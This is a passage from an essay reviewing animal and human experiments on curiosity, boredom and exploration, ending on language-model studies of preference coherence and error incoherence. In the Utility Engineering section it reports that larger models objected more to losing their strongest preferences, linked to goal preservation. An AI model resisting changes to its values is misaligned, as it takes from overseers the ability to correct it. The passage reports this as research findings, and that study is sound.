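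Nissen tested 20 adult male rats taken straight from cages with plenty of food, water and room to run. Each rat could cross an electrified grid to reach a box of winding alleys containing wood shavings, wooden blocks, corks and a rubber mat. After each crossing, Nissen let the rat explore for about ten seconds and then put it back at the start. These rats crossed more often than others that could reach only an empty compartment, or food or water they didn't need.

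| What was beyond the grid | State of the rats | Average crossings in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Box to explore | Well fed and watered | 6.0 |
| Food | Not hungry | 2.7 |
| Water | Not thirsty | 3.7 |
| Small empty compartment | A day after mating | 3.0 |
| A mate | When the sex drive was strongest | 13.8 |
| Food | After three days without it | 18.2 |
| Water | After one day without it | 20.4 |
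| Their own litter | Soon after giving birth | 22.4 |

Nissen considered his result suggestive but not conclusive, because the rats varied so much. One made 23 of the group's 120 crossings. The box was also much larger than the compartments in the other tests, so the rats might have crossed to get space to run. Nissen thought this unlikely, since they could exercise in their cages.

Warden ranked exploration as the weakest of the five drives, but the comparison was uneven because the hungry rats had gone three days without food, whereas nobody had deprived the exploring rats of novelty. Nissen had considered shutting them in a small, opaque box beforehand, but decided against it because they would then have wanted exercise as well. A weak drive can also interfere with a strong one. Five mothers whose litters were in an unfamiliar cage crossed only about half as often as mothers whose litters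 were in their birth cage. Warden thought the urge to explore the new surroundings had caused the difference.

Nissen also considered whether rats might learn to like new places. A hungry young animal moves about and sometimes finds food, so it could come to associate novelty with food and be attracted to it. His own rats had little chance to learn this, because they grew up in uniform cages where food was always available and exploring brought no particular reward. He conceded that the association might instead have formed over the history of the species, which is close to Singh and colleagues' idea that natural selection builds in curiosity.

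Harry Harlow's experiments made it even less plausible that animals explore only because they have learned to associate exploring with food. In 1950 he and his colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle made of latches, with no food or other reward for opening it. The monkeys learned to open it, kept doing so day after day, and got better at it. An animal that likes something only because it has come with food usually loses interest once the food stops coming, but these monkeys kept opening a puzzle that had never come with food. When the researchers later added food, the monkeys made more mistakes.

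In a later experiment, Butler and Harlow (1954) kept monkeys in a dimly lit space and let them solve puzzles to reach a door with a view into the next room. Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a page from a psychology textbook, reports that the monkeys learned quickly, and that seeing a toy train was a stronger incentive than seeing a bowl of fruit. If the monkeys had liked looking only because they associated it with food, they should have preferred to look at the fruit.

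Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, describes an unpublished experiment in which rats could reach food by a short, direct path or by a longer one that varied and required a search. They very often took the longer one. Both paths led to food, so hunger doesn't explain why they put off eating.

The rats could still have had an instrumental reason to explore, like Ana, who tries new restaurants because she wants better dinners later. A rat that knows several routes will cope better if one is blocked. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to offer the rat information it could never use and show that the rat understood this, which is much harder with a rat than with a person.

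### Brain size and innovation

Hebb thought the old list of drives failed most obviously for the "higher" animals, and most of his examples are chimpanzees. Infants raised in a nursery were terrified of strangers, although no stranger had ever hurt them. Some chimpanzees panicked at the sight of a model of a human head. Young adolescents petted one another for nonsexual reasons. If Hebb is right, more intelligent animals may tend to have more final values.

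A list of striking cases can't establish this, because nobody had searched as carefully for odd motives in rats. The number of drives also depends on how finely a theorist divides them. Hebb was willing to group exploring, handling objects and seeking out problems under a single drive, and warned against multiplying drives "beyond reason".

Biologists have since turned to reports of innovation in the scientific literature, which are easier to count. An innovation might be eating an unusual food or using a new technique. They adjust the counts for how much each species has been studied. If one species has 20 reports in 2,000 papers and another has 5 in 100, the second has fewer reports but five times as many per paper.

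According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates*, innovation and tool use are more common in birds and primates with larger brains. In birds, this relationship holds for brain size relative to body size and for the relative size of some forebrain areas that resemble parts of the mammalian cortex. It doesn't hold for absolute brain size, because ostriches, emus and turkeys have very large bodies but poor cognitive skills. Lefebvre and Sol found that the relationship was equally strong whether researchers measured the whole brain or only these forebrain areas, and however they corrected for body size.

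Primate species with a larger isocortex, the layered outer part of the brain, innovate more and use more tools, whether or not researchers correct for body size. Reader and Laland (2002) found that members of these species also learn more from one another. Social learning could make a species look inventive even if few of its members explore, because scientists can more easily notice one animal's discovery once the others copy it.

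Brain size is only a rough stand-in for intelligence. *The lemur baseline* explains that large brains use a lot of energy, so biologists assume that the extra size brings some benefit. That benefit might be faster learning in general, but it might also be a better memory for where fruit ripens, more skill at getting food out of shells, or an ability to cope with many companions. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017), Dunbar and Shultz observe that sound evidence supports each of the main hypotheses.

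The answer also depends on how brain size is measured. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, combined 44 published analyses of primate brains. Cognition and social life were consistently related to the absolute size of the brain and of the neocortex (also called the isocortex), while diet and life history were related to brain size relative to the body. Absolute size therefore seems to be the better guide to cognition among primates, although it does not predict innovation among birds.

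Testing animals directly avoids some of these problems. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) gave two tasks to 96 lemurs from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on the social task but not on the nonsocial one. The researchers call the relationship between brain size and cognition "equivocal". If an animal can be good at social tasks but ordinary at others, a single ranking of species by intelligence won't be very informative.

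Related species also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose ten species of crow have large brains and often innovate, while ten species of pigeon have small brains and rarely do. If the first crow had both traits and its descendants inherited them, the 20 species provide only one difference in innovation to explain, and anything else that separates crows from pigeons might explain it equally well. Biologists can use family trees to allow for shared ancestry, but the result then depends on the tree and on assumptions about how traits evolve.

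Even a perfect correlation between intelligence and innovation would not show that clever animals value novelty. A bird that finds a new way to open a nut may be curious, or it may be hungry and good at solving problems. The counts include only discoveries that someone saw and published, so a species that explored seldom but learned a great deal each time would have a higher count than one that explored constantly and found nothing. The first species would resemble Flimm's larger networks, which switched less often but chose their switches better.

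### Curiosity and caution across species

An animal doesn't need a large brain to explore. Pelz and Kidd (2020), in *The elaboration of exploratory play*, cite evidence of exploration in mammals, birds, crabs, bees, ants, moths and a roundworm with only 302 nerve cells. The worm might just follow a simple rule, such as moving further away when food runs out, without anything we would call an interest in new places.

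Humans are at the other extreme. Pelz and Kidd write that humans explore more than other species and will give up more for the opportunity. But curiosity doesn't rise steadily from worms to humans. Wild primates are far less curious than humans and far more afraid of new things, even orangutans, which are long-lived and among our closest relatives.

Their caution is reasonable, because a monkey that searches unfamiliar foliage for fruit has less time for the trees it knows, and it may meet a predator or eat something poisonous. In the theorems about dangerous worlds, a learner that cannot recover from its mistakes may likewise do best to leave some things untried. An intelligent animal may be able to learn what is safe by watching its mother, and so need to explore less.

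Sofia Forss and colleagues reported in 2015 that wild orangutans tended to avoid unfamiliar objects, whereas captive ones approached them readily. Captive animals have no predators and don't have to search for food, and most of the new things they encounter are harmless. The difference can't be due to the species' intelligence, since both groups are orangutans. So when a study compares one species in zoos with another in the wild, much of any difference in curiosity may come from how the animals live.

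Pelz and Kidd report that even when researchers remove nearly all the risk, most primates explore and innovate far less than humans do, so safety doesn't explain the whole difference. The rest may be due to intelligence, to our long childhood, when adults protect us while we try things out, or to a culture that passes on what we discover. Humans differ from other apes in all three ways, so we can't separate these explanations by comparing other apes with this one unusual species.

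### Boredom in caged mink

Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, looked for a way to tell whether an animal is bored. They reasoned that a bored animal should take more interest than usual in everything, even unpleasant things, because any stimulation is better than none. An apathetic animal should take less interest in everything. An animal that can no longer feel pleasure should lose interest in rewards but not in things it dislikes.

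Researchers tested 29 mink that had spent about seven months in one of two kinds of housing. Sixteen lived in bare wire cages, 75 centimetres long and 60 wide, each with a nest box. The other 13 had the same kind of cage, plus a tunnel to a larger one with running water, shelves and toys, where they were given a new object every month.

Each mink then encountered a series of stimuli at its home cage, for five minutes at a time:

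| Expected to be | Stimuli |
|---|---|
| Unpleasant | A puff of air, the moving silhouette of an eagle, a glove used for handling mink, the smell of bobcat urine |
| Neutral or ambiguous | A plastic bottle, a maraca, a peppermint scent, a scented candle |
| Rewarding | A moving toothbrush to chase and, for males only, female faeces |

The mink from bare cages touched stimuli of every kind sooner than the others did, and spent more time touching and facing them. They weren't more fearful, and they ate no more ordinary food. They did eat more treats, such as pieces of hot dog, but this difference (P = 0.037) did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0043 that Meagher and Mason set because they ran so many tests. The mink showed no sign of apathy or of a reduced capacity for pleasure.

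Boredom explains this pattern well, but other explanations are possible. The mink in the richer cages had received a new toy every month, so an unfamiliar bottle may have seemed less remarkable to them. The experiment also measured the animals' interest, not how they felt. Part of Meagher and Mason's case that the bare cages were unpleasant is that people in similar situations, such as prisoners serving life sentences, say monotony is hard to bear.

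Other studies have had conflicting results. *Early-life enrichment in American mink (Neogale vison)* notes that mink with objects in their cages have been less fearful in some tests and sometimes more exploratory. Findings in other species also differ on whether bare housing makes animals explore more or less. Meagher and Mason point out that earlier experiments used only a few stimuli, so fear of a particular object could have hidden a general interest in new things. A recent review, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, lists boredom among the problems that richer housing seems to reduce, but says researchers still need to find out whether all individuals benefit equally.

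Recognising boredom without running ten tests would be useful. Mink that spent more time lying still with their eyes open tended to be more interested in the stimuli, while mink that paced tended to be less interested. So an animal that looks restless may be less bored than one that looks idle. None of these links met the stricter statistical standard, and Meagher and Mason say other researchers need to replicate the findings.

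The mink experiment comes close to the test that Nissen decided not to run. Animals with little to do seem to seek stimulation more eagerly, just as hungry animals do with food. A mink has little to gain from investigating a puff of air, because its keepers will feed it regardless of what it learns. Its interest looks more like a desire for stimulation than a calculation about useful information, although the mink may not know that the information is useless.

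The experiment doesn't show whether more intelligent animals are more easily bored. Meagher and Mason suggest using their method to find out whether apes and dolphins are especially prone to boredom, as people have long supposed. They also mention a rival idea, that the animals most at risk are opportunists such as raccoons and wolves, which eat many kinds of food. To separate the effects of intelligence and diet, researchers would have to test clever animals with narrow diets and less clever ones with broad diets. If only the broad diet mattered, boredom would depend on an animal's way of life and not on its intelligence.

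### When one reward crowds out the others

An animal with several drives usually moves from one activity to another, because eating makes it less hungry and a familiar place becomes less interesting. Olds and Milner discovered an exception in 1954. They put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to deliver a small electric current. When the electrodes were in certain places, the rats pressed the lever repeatedly, sometimes hundreds of times an hour. Hebb, who explained motivation largely by a single system that arouses the whole brain, admitted that this finding was hard to fit into his theory.

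In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats only a short session each day in which to press a lever for either food or electrical brain stimulation. Some rats pressed for stimulation so persistently that they starved.

This could happen without any change in what an animal values. For example, suppose a rat has ten hours a day and values *a* hours of eating and *b* hours of exploring at √*a* + √*b*, the same formula as for music and friends in an earlier example. It then spends five hours on each. Now add a lever that is worth *c* for every hour of pressing, however long the rat has already been pressing it.

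| Value of the lever per hour (*c*) | Time spent eating | Time spent exploring | Time spent at the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 hours | 5 hours | None |
| 1 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 9½ hours |
| 3 | Under 2 minutes | Under 2 minutes | Nearly 10 hours |

The rat values food and exploration as much in the last row as in the first. It gives them up because each further hour of either is worth less than the one before, while the lever never loses its value. An agent with many final values can therefore behave almost like a single-minded optimiser if it finds one strong reward that doesn't wear off. Metoyer's simulated agents had the same problem when he gave them a button that satisfied all their needs at once.

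Routtenberg and Lindy's experiment was an extreme case. The rats had to get a whole day's food during the same short session, and wild rats never receive electrical brain stimulation. Natural selection has had a long time to limit animals' appetite for food, but it has had no chance to do the same for this stimulation. So a brain with many goals may be stable in the environment where it evolved but fragile in others.

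The rats also didn't choose to have the electrodes implanted. According to Everitt and colleagues' theorem, an agent would refuse the operation if it judged the future by its present goals, could foresee starving at the lever, and cared enough about staying alive. A rat can't foresee that it will starve. Greater intelligence could help an animal avoid such a trap, but it could also help the animal build one, as people have done with addictive drugs.

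## Experiments on people

Experimenters can tell people exactly how many choices they have left. People explore less when they have fewer choices left, and so less use for what they learn. But they also seek out new things when they have little or nothing to gain, and sometimes give up rewards to escape boredom.

### Exploring because it pays

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, used a game called the horizon task. A player chooses between two slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. One machine pays more on average, but its payments vary from turn to turn. The computer dictates the first four choices. In some games the player has to try each machine twice. In others she has to try one machine once and the other three times, so she knows less about the machine she tried once. She then makes either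 one free choice or six, and she knows from the start how many she will get.

The forced choices solve a problem with many earlier experiments. People who choose freely from the start return to the machine that pays well and so learn more about it. The unfamiliar machine is then usually the one that has paid badly, and it is hard to tell whether people avoid it because it is unfamiliar or because of its low payouts. In the horizon task, the researchers control what the player has seen before her first free choice, and they analyse only that choice.

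*Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration* (Geana, 2015) gives detailed results for the players, who were 31 Princeton students. Suppose one machine has paid 52, 55 and 58, and the other has paid 47 on its only trial. When the less familiar machine's average was 8 points lower, as it is here, students with six choices left still picked it half the time. They picked it less often when they had only one choice. Geana measures this preference as an information bonus, the number of points that an option's unfamiliarity is worth to the player. The bonus was larger with six choices than with one for 25 of the 30 people in the analysis.

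Random exploration also increased in long games, where 28 of the 30 players chose less consistently, even when they had tried both machines equally often. Choosing less consistently is a crude way to explore, but it doesn't require the player to work out what the information is worth. The two kinds of exploration seem to work differently. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found that how heavily people discount future rewards is related only to directed exploration.

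A constant liking for unfamiliar machines can't explain these results, because it would have been just as strong in the short games. The students evidently recognised when information would be useful, as an ideal player would. However, their information bonus was larger than an ideal player's, and they made some choices at random, which an ideal player would not do. They may have misjudged what the information was worth or liked having it. The task can't distinguish between these explanations.

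### New options that are likely to be worse

In an experiment in *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Gershman and Niv, 2015), 15 students played farmers on a series of planets. On each turn, a student planted either a familiar crop, which she knew would succeed half the time, or a second crop, which stayed available for 9 to 19 turns before a new one replaced it. These changing crops succeeded 75 per cent of the time on fertile planets and 25 per cent on infertile ones. When the earlier crops on a planet had succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time, students still chose a brand-new crop over the familiar one more than 40 per cent of the time.

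The students could have had good reason to try a new crop, even though the familiar one had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding and the earlier crops had succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. A new crop might have been better, and a student could then have kept planting it. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a new crop always succeeds, and that otherwise it succeeds one time in nine. Its chance of succeeding on the first turn is then 20 per cent. Over 14 turns, she can expect 7 successes if she plants only the familiar crop, and about 7.3 if she plants the new crop until it first fails and then switches to the familiar one.

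All the changing crops on an infertile planet were equally poor, so trying them was a waste. The students appear to have partly learned this, because they planted poor crops less often after some time on a planet.

In another experiment, Gershman and Niv asked 14 students to predict whether a crop would succeed and showed them the result whatever they answered, so no answer could gain them extra information. The students expected more from a new crop on planets where earlier crops had done well, but they sometimes expected more from it than the earlier crops had delivered on average. Some of the apparent taste for novelty was therefore probably optimism. An optimist who cares only about her harvest will try new crops because she expects them to be good, and enough bad harvests should end her optimism.

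### Exploring with nothing better to find

An experimenter needs people who know they have already found the best reward to separate a taste for novelty from hope of a better one. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, created this situation with a maze of pictures. Each picture had three discs below it, and clicking a disc led to another picture. Three prize pictures were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and people had to reach a prize five times. Partway along the route to the prizes, one disc led to a group of 50 pictures. In that group, two of the discs below each picture led to another random picture in the group, and the third always led back to the route.

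The researchers arranged the maze so that each person would find the same prize every time. Some people always found the 4-franc prize and knew that no prize was worth more, yet some of them kept visiting the random pictures. People who had found only the 2-franc prize spent more time with these pictures and searched just as long in the fifth round as in the second. An agent that wanted to improve its model of the maze would have lost interest as it learned that the moves were random.

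Modirshanechi and colleagues compared people's choices with four computer models, and the best match was the one that favoured the pictures it had seen least often. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, had already found that novelty drives people's exploration before they find their first reward. The new result suggests that novelty can also distract them afterwards, much as the noisy television distracted an artificial agent. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare this to endless scrolling on social media.

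Some of the explorers may have been lost. When the researchers asked people to draw the maze afterwards, at least three quarters of them got each link on the main path right, but only 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly. Others may have been looking for a shortcut. The analysis may also have missed some of the keenest explorers, because the researchers excluded four people who had taken more than three times as many steps as their group's average. The researchers assumed these people weren't paying attention, but three of the four had found the 4-franc prize.

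The winning model is also complicated, with about 30 adjustable numbers, and its designers see it as a summary of behaviour rather than an account of how people think. Still, the 4-franc group is one of the closest human equivalents to Ben on his last evening in town.

### What makes a task boring

*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people are bored when they have nothing left to learn. In the first experiment, 25 students repeatedly guessed the next number a machine would produce, and earned more points for closer guesses. They played three versions of the game and rated their boredom as they went. In the second experiment, students could leave a game at any time and start another, which could be any of the three versions.

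| Numbers the machine produced | What a player could learn | Boredom | When players could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown before the guess | Nothing, since she already knew the answer | Highest | They left early |
| Scattered around a fixed average | The average | Lowest | They stayed longest |
| Completely random | Nothing that would improve her guesses | In between | They left early |

Across all three versions, players tended to be less bored the more their guesses improved during a game. The ratings therefore fit a reward for learning progress better than a reward for surprise, which would have made the random numbers the most interesting. People did keep returning to the random part of the picture maze, but that part contained 50 different pictures. People may want both unfamiliar things and things they can learn, and a game of random numbers offers little of either.

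The second experiment is more striking because boredom led students to give up points. In one kind of game, they could see the answers and so get a perfect score on every turn, for up to a hundred turns. Nobody stayed to the end, and students were more likely to leave this kind of game after a single turn than either of the other two. Leaving a game didn't shorten the session, which lasted about fifty minutes however many games they played. Each student had been promised a performance-based bonus of up to $7.

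Leaving a rewarding task can be sensible if what a person learns elsewhere will help her later. Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem*, built a mathematical model of this and designed a game to test it. The player is an archer who faces seven waves of up to 35 enemies, worth one point each, and then has a single shot at their overlord, worth 30 points. The enemies in each wave appear around a central position, which differs between waves, and these central positions are scattered around the overlord's. The archer has 150 arrows for the waves and can run away from a wave at any time.

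If she fires 35 arrows at each wave until she runs out, she will see only five waves. If she fires about 21 at each, she will see all seven, and her typical error in guessing the overlord's position will be about 15 per cent smaller, assuming that waves differ from the overlord as much as enemies differ from their own wave. An archer who cares only about points may therefore leave a wave just as she is getting good at hitting it. The students in the guessing game had no such reason to leave when they could see the answers. Geana and colleagues suggest that they may have been following a general bias towards exploring, which evolution or upbringing instilled because exploring usually helps in a world more varied than a guessing game.

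Boredom also depends on what else a person could be doing. In a third experiment, 40 students played the horizon task after learning what they would do next. Those who expected to watch an interesting video found the task more boring than those who expected to count the words in an article about mathematical typography. The more bored the students were, the more they explored in long games. The researchers found no clear link in short games, where exploring was useless, so boredom may have made people explore mainly when it could help them. But each group had only about ten students, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a link in short games.

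The next activity did not affect how much anyone should explore the slot machines. If looking forward to a video makes people explore more, boredom is a poor guide to what exploring is worth in the current task. It may be a better guide over a whole day, when people can usually switch to something else.

### Hunger and appetite

Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, had people choose 300 times between two buttons, neither of which earned money or points. Each press produced a picture or a spoken word. One button always produced the same item, while the other drew from 449 pictures or 300 words. After a few dozen presses, people chose the varied button about 80 per cent of the time.

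In a further experiment, 148 people chose between picture collections of different sizes. They showed a stronger preference for variety when choosing between 8 pictures and 1 than between 64 and 8, although the larger collection was eight times the size of the smaller in both cases. Seiler and colleagues explain this by the entropy, or unpredictability, of the pictures each person had actually seen.

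If all *n* pictures are equally likely, the entropy is log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, so the difference between the two collections should be 3 bits in both comparisons. But each comparison lasted only 100 presses. Someone who pressed each button 50 times would see about 35 of the 64 pictures, so the entropy of the pictures she saw would differ by about 2.1 bits between the 64-picture and 8-picture buttons. The difference between 8 pictures and 1 would be about 2.9 bits.

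These people had nothing to gain from seeing another picture, so their preference is good evidence that they wanted variety, or relief from repetition, for its own sake. It doesn't show how much they wanted it, because they gave up nothing to get it. The guessing game, where students gave up perfect scores, is better evidence of that.

Seiler and colleagues attribute the preference to boredom rather than curiosity. People found the task unpleasant and dull, much as they imagined boredom, whereas they imagined curiosity as pleasant and exciting. In one group of 53 people, those who reported more boredom also avoided the repetitive button more, though the correlation was modest (0.32). In *Boredom and curiosity*, Seiler and Dan (2024) compare boredom to hunger and curiosity to appetite. Boredom drives a person away from a situation that gives her too little information, while curiosity draws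 her towards something in particular. For example, someone in a waiting room may pick up a magazine because she is bored and keep reading because she has become curious.

A bored person may want information for its own sake, as a hungry animal wants food. This would support Yudkowsky's claim that humans value novelty as an end in itself.

### Whether cleverer people are more open

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure openness to experience, a personality trait that includes an interest in ideas, art and unfamiliar activities. A 2022 meta-analysis by Jeromy Anglim and colleagues combined data from more than 160,000 people and found a correlation of 0.20 between openness and intelligence. Of the five main personality traits, openness had the strongest link with intelligence, but the link is still weak. Someone who scores higher than about five in six people on an intelligence test will,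 on average, be more open than about 58 per cent of people.

Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, is more closely related to ability. Sophie von Stumm and Phillip Ackerman reviewed this and similar traits in 2013 and found an average correlation of about 0.3 with measures of adult intellect. But those measures included school performance and general knowledge, which depend on how much people have studied as well as how well they reason.

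The same problem affects openness. Anglim and colleagues found that openness correlated more strongly with tests of acquired knowledge than with tests of reasoning about unfamiliar material. Curious people may know more because they read more, in which case the interest comes before the ability. Education could also increase both. The questionnaires may also measure ability indirectly, because someone who understands abstract ideas easily is more likely to say she enjoys them. Within openness, the strongest links were with intellectual interests and unconventionality, so we can infer little from the overall correlation about whether clever people want more variety in food or travel.

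*Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* reports that researchers can measure a person's style of exploration across different bandit tasks, but that this style isn't linked to the person's answers on personality questionnaires. In such a task, a person with wide interests might still see no reason to try the worse of two slot machines.

Proneness to boredom also doesn't seem to go with a richer mental life. Watt and Blanchard reported in 1994 that people with a high need for cognition were less prone to boredom. Seiler and Dan cite a study in which more open people were more curious but less easily bored. Across several studies, the correlation between being easily bored and being curious ranges from about −0.3 to +0.5, so frequent boredom is a poor sign of open-ended goals. A person with many interests can often find something to think about in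 a waiting room, while someone who is easily bored may want stimulation but struggle to find any that satisfies her.

Even a strong correlation would concern only differences among people, all of whom have much the same evolved drives.

### Exploration from childhood to adulthood

In several experiments, adults explore less than children, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people became more exploratory as they became more capable. Eric Schulz, Charley Wu and colleagues (2019) asked 110 children aged 7 to 11 and 50 adults to search for rewards on a grid where neighbouring squares tended to have similar values. The children explored more and earned less. They were more attracted to squares they were uncertain about, and slower to generalise from one square to its neighbours. The researchers found no reliable difference in how randomly the two groups chose.

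Anna Giron and colleagues (2023) studied 281 people aged 5 to 55 with the same kind of task. The way people searched changed rapidly during childhood and little after that. Adults were less drawn to uncertain options, chose less randomly, and generalised more widely from what they had seen. The researchers also used several algorithms to look for a better balance of these tendencies, and none reliably improved on the adults' balance. At least in this task, adults explored less because they had become better at the task.

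Exploring less can also leave adults with false beliefs. Emily Liquin and Alison Gopnik (2022) designed a game in which players could approach or avoid a series of objects, some of which brought a reward and others a penalty. A player who had a bad experience and then avoided everything similar could never discover that only some of those objects were harmful. Young children took more chances than adults and learned the true rule better, although they too expected exploring to bring penalties. Adults learned the rule as well as the children when they saw the kind of evidence that children had gathered, so they had done worse because they collected too little evidence.

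Gopnik proposes that childhood evolved as a way to divide exploration and exploitation between two stages of life. Adults feed and protect children, who are free to try things that bring no immediate reward. By the time they have to support themselves, they have learned much of what they need. She compares this to simulated annealing, a computer method for solving problems that starts with large random changes and gradually makes smaller ones. The large changes keep the search from settling too early on a mediocre answer, and the smaller ones refine a good answer.

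If she is right, children explore more and adults lose interest because children know less, have more protection and have longer to use what they learn, not because adults are more intelligent. Those differences would also make an ideal learner with one fixed goal explore early and settle down later.

Exploration doesn't decline in every respect, either. Leah Somerville, Wilson and colleagues gave the horizon task to 149 people aged 12 to 28. Seeking information specifically when there was time to use it emerged during adolescence, while random exploration changed little. So as people grow up they may, like Flimm's larger networks, become less eager to explore in general but better at judging when to do it. Random exploration seems to fall later in life, according to *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, which compared people of different ages on the horizon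 task.

None of these tasks measures how many final values people have. Adults may try fewer squares on a grid but care about things that few seven-year-olds have thought about, such as a profession, a political cause or the welfare of their grandchildren.

### Goals that people make up

People also set themselves goals they don't need. A child decides to cross the room without touching the carpet, and an adult spends years trying to climb every mountain above a certain height. In experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz, four- and five-year-olds took efficient routes when they had a practical purpose, but went to unnecessary trouble when playing. They could tell the two situations apart, so their inefficiency in play wasn't a failure of planning.

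Chu, Joshua Tenenbaum and Schulz argue in *In Praise of Folly* (2024) that people often pursue goals with no obvious practical use, and that some of these goals don't seem aimed at gaining information either. They think people's willingness to take up such goals is valuable because a goal gives structure to their thinking. A child who wants to cross the room without touching the carpet has to consider what a cushion can bear and how far she can jump, and she can tell whether a plan would work. Other people can later use her ideas, even if they don't care about her game.

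This is the closest human evidence of agents forming new final values, but the new goals may derive from old ones. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes players who temporarily take on the goal of winning because they want the experience of struggling for it. They try to win, but afterwards they may not mind having lost. For such a player, winning is an end within the game, but she adopted it for the sake of something she already valued. Bostrom's future parent may be in the same position.

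Whether a made-up goal has become a final value depends partly on whether the person still pursues it when it stops being fun. A child who stops playing the carpet game when dinner is ready probably wanted to play more than she wanted to avoid the carpet. A climber who no longer enjoys the mountains and expects no admiration, but still wants to finish the list, may have acquired a new final value, possibly a very narrow one.

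## Tests of language models

A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then, usually, to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers often release one design in several sizes, so researchers can ask a weak model and a strong one the same questions, with few of the other differences that complicate comparisons between species.

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a model whose output expresses a preference for novelty may only be repeating what people say. Stronger models are usually better at imitating people as well as at solving problems. Models also respond to small changes in their instructions, so instructing a model to be curious is likely to produce curious behaviour.

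### Preferences that fit together

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They drew the pairs from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They put each question several times, swapped the order of the options, and then looked for values that would predict the choices. In their statistical model, the value of an outcome varies around an average *μ* with variance *σ*², and the chance of preferring *x* to *y* is

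Φ((*μ*<sub>*x*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>*x*</sub>² + *σ*<sub>*y*</sub>²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. If *x* averages 1, *y* averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the chance is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

The formula predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the groups of three outcomes that the researchers sampled. A model that chose at random would have them in 25 per cent, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated value more than 60 per cent of the time.

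So stronger models have more consistent preferences, but consistent preferences can rest on one final value or many. The ranking for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave weight to the lives of people in different countries and to the well-being of particular people and of other AI systems. When the researchers varied only the quantity of a good, the curve U = *a* ln N + *b* often fitted well, where U is utility and N is the quantity. On that curve, going from 10 units to 100 adds as much value as going from 100 to 1,000, so an agent with several such goods would normally want some of each. But the researchers wrote the list of outcomes, so they chose how varied it was. They didn't count final values or test Ngo's prediction that many values will merge into a few.

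Mazeika and colleagues also presented models with futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models objected more to losing their strongest preferences, which fits the argument for goal preservation, though the researchers say this doesn't show that current models resist being changed. Larger models also came closer to discounting delayed money as people do, along a hyperbolic curve, which suggests that their preferences are less consistent over time. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but take the $100 when day 30 comes.

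The study's main weakness is that it records only how models answer when they have to choose "A" or "B". It also averages over both orders of the options, so a model that always answers "A" looks indifferent when it is ignoring the question. Nor do the models provide independent evidence. Their values became more alike as they became more capable, which Mazeika and colleagues think is probably because they learn from much of the same text. A more capable model may simply be better at reproducing the ranking implied by that text.

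### Mistakes that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem to contradict this, because they found that larger models are sometimes less coherent. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

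They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions tend to take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about equally accurate but had higher error-incoherence. Even this difference may reflect the questions more than the models, since a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible.

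The effect of size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but equally or slightly more incoherent on the hardest ones, where the results were noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks did better, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error.

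A ratio like this can rise while a model becomes steadier, as in an invented example:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Larger model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 75% |

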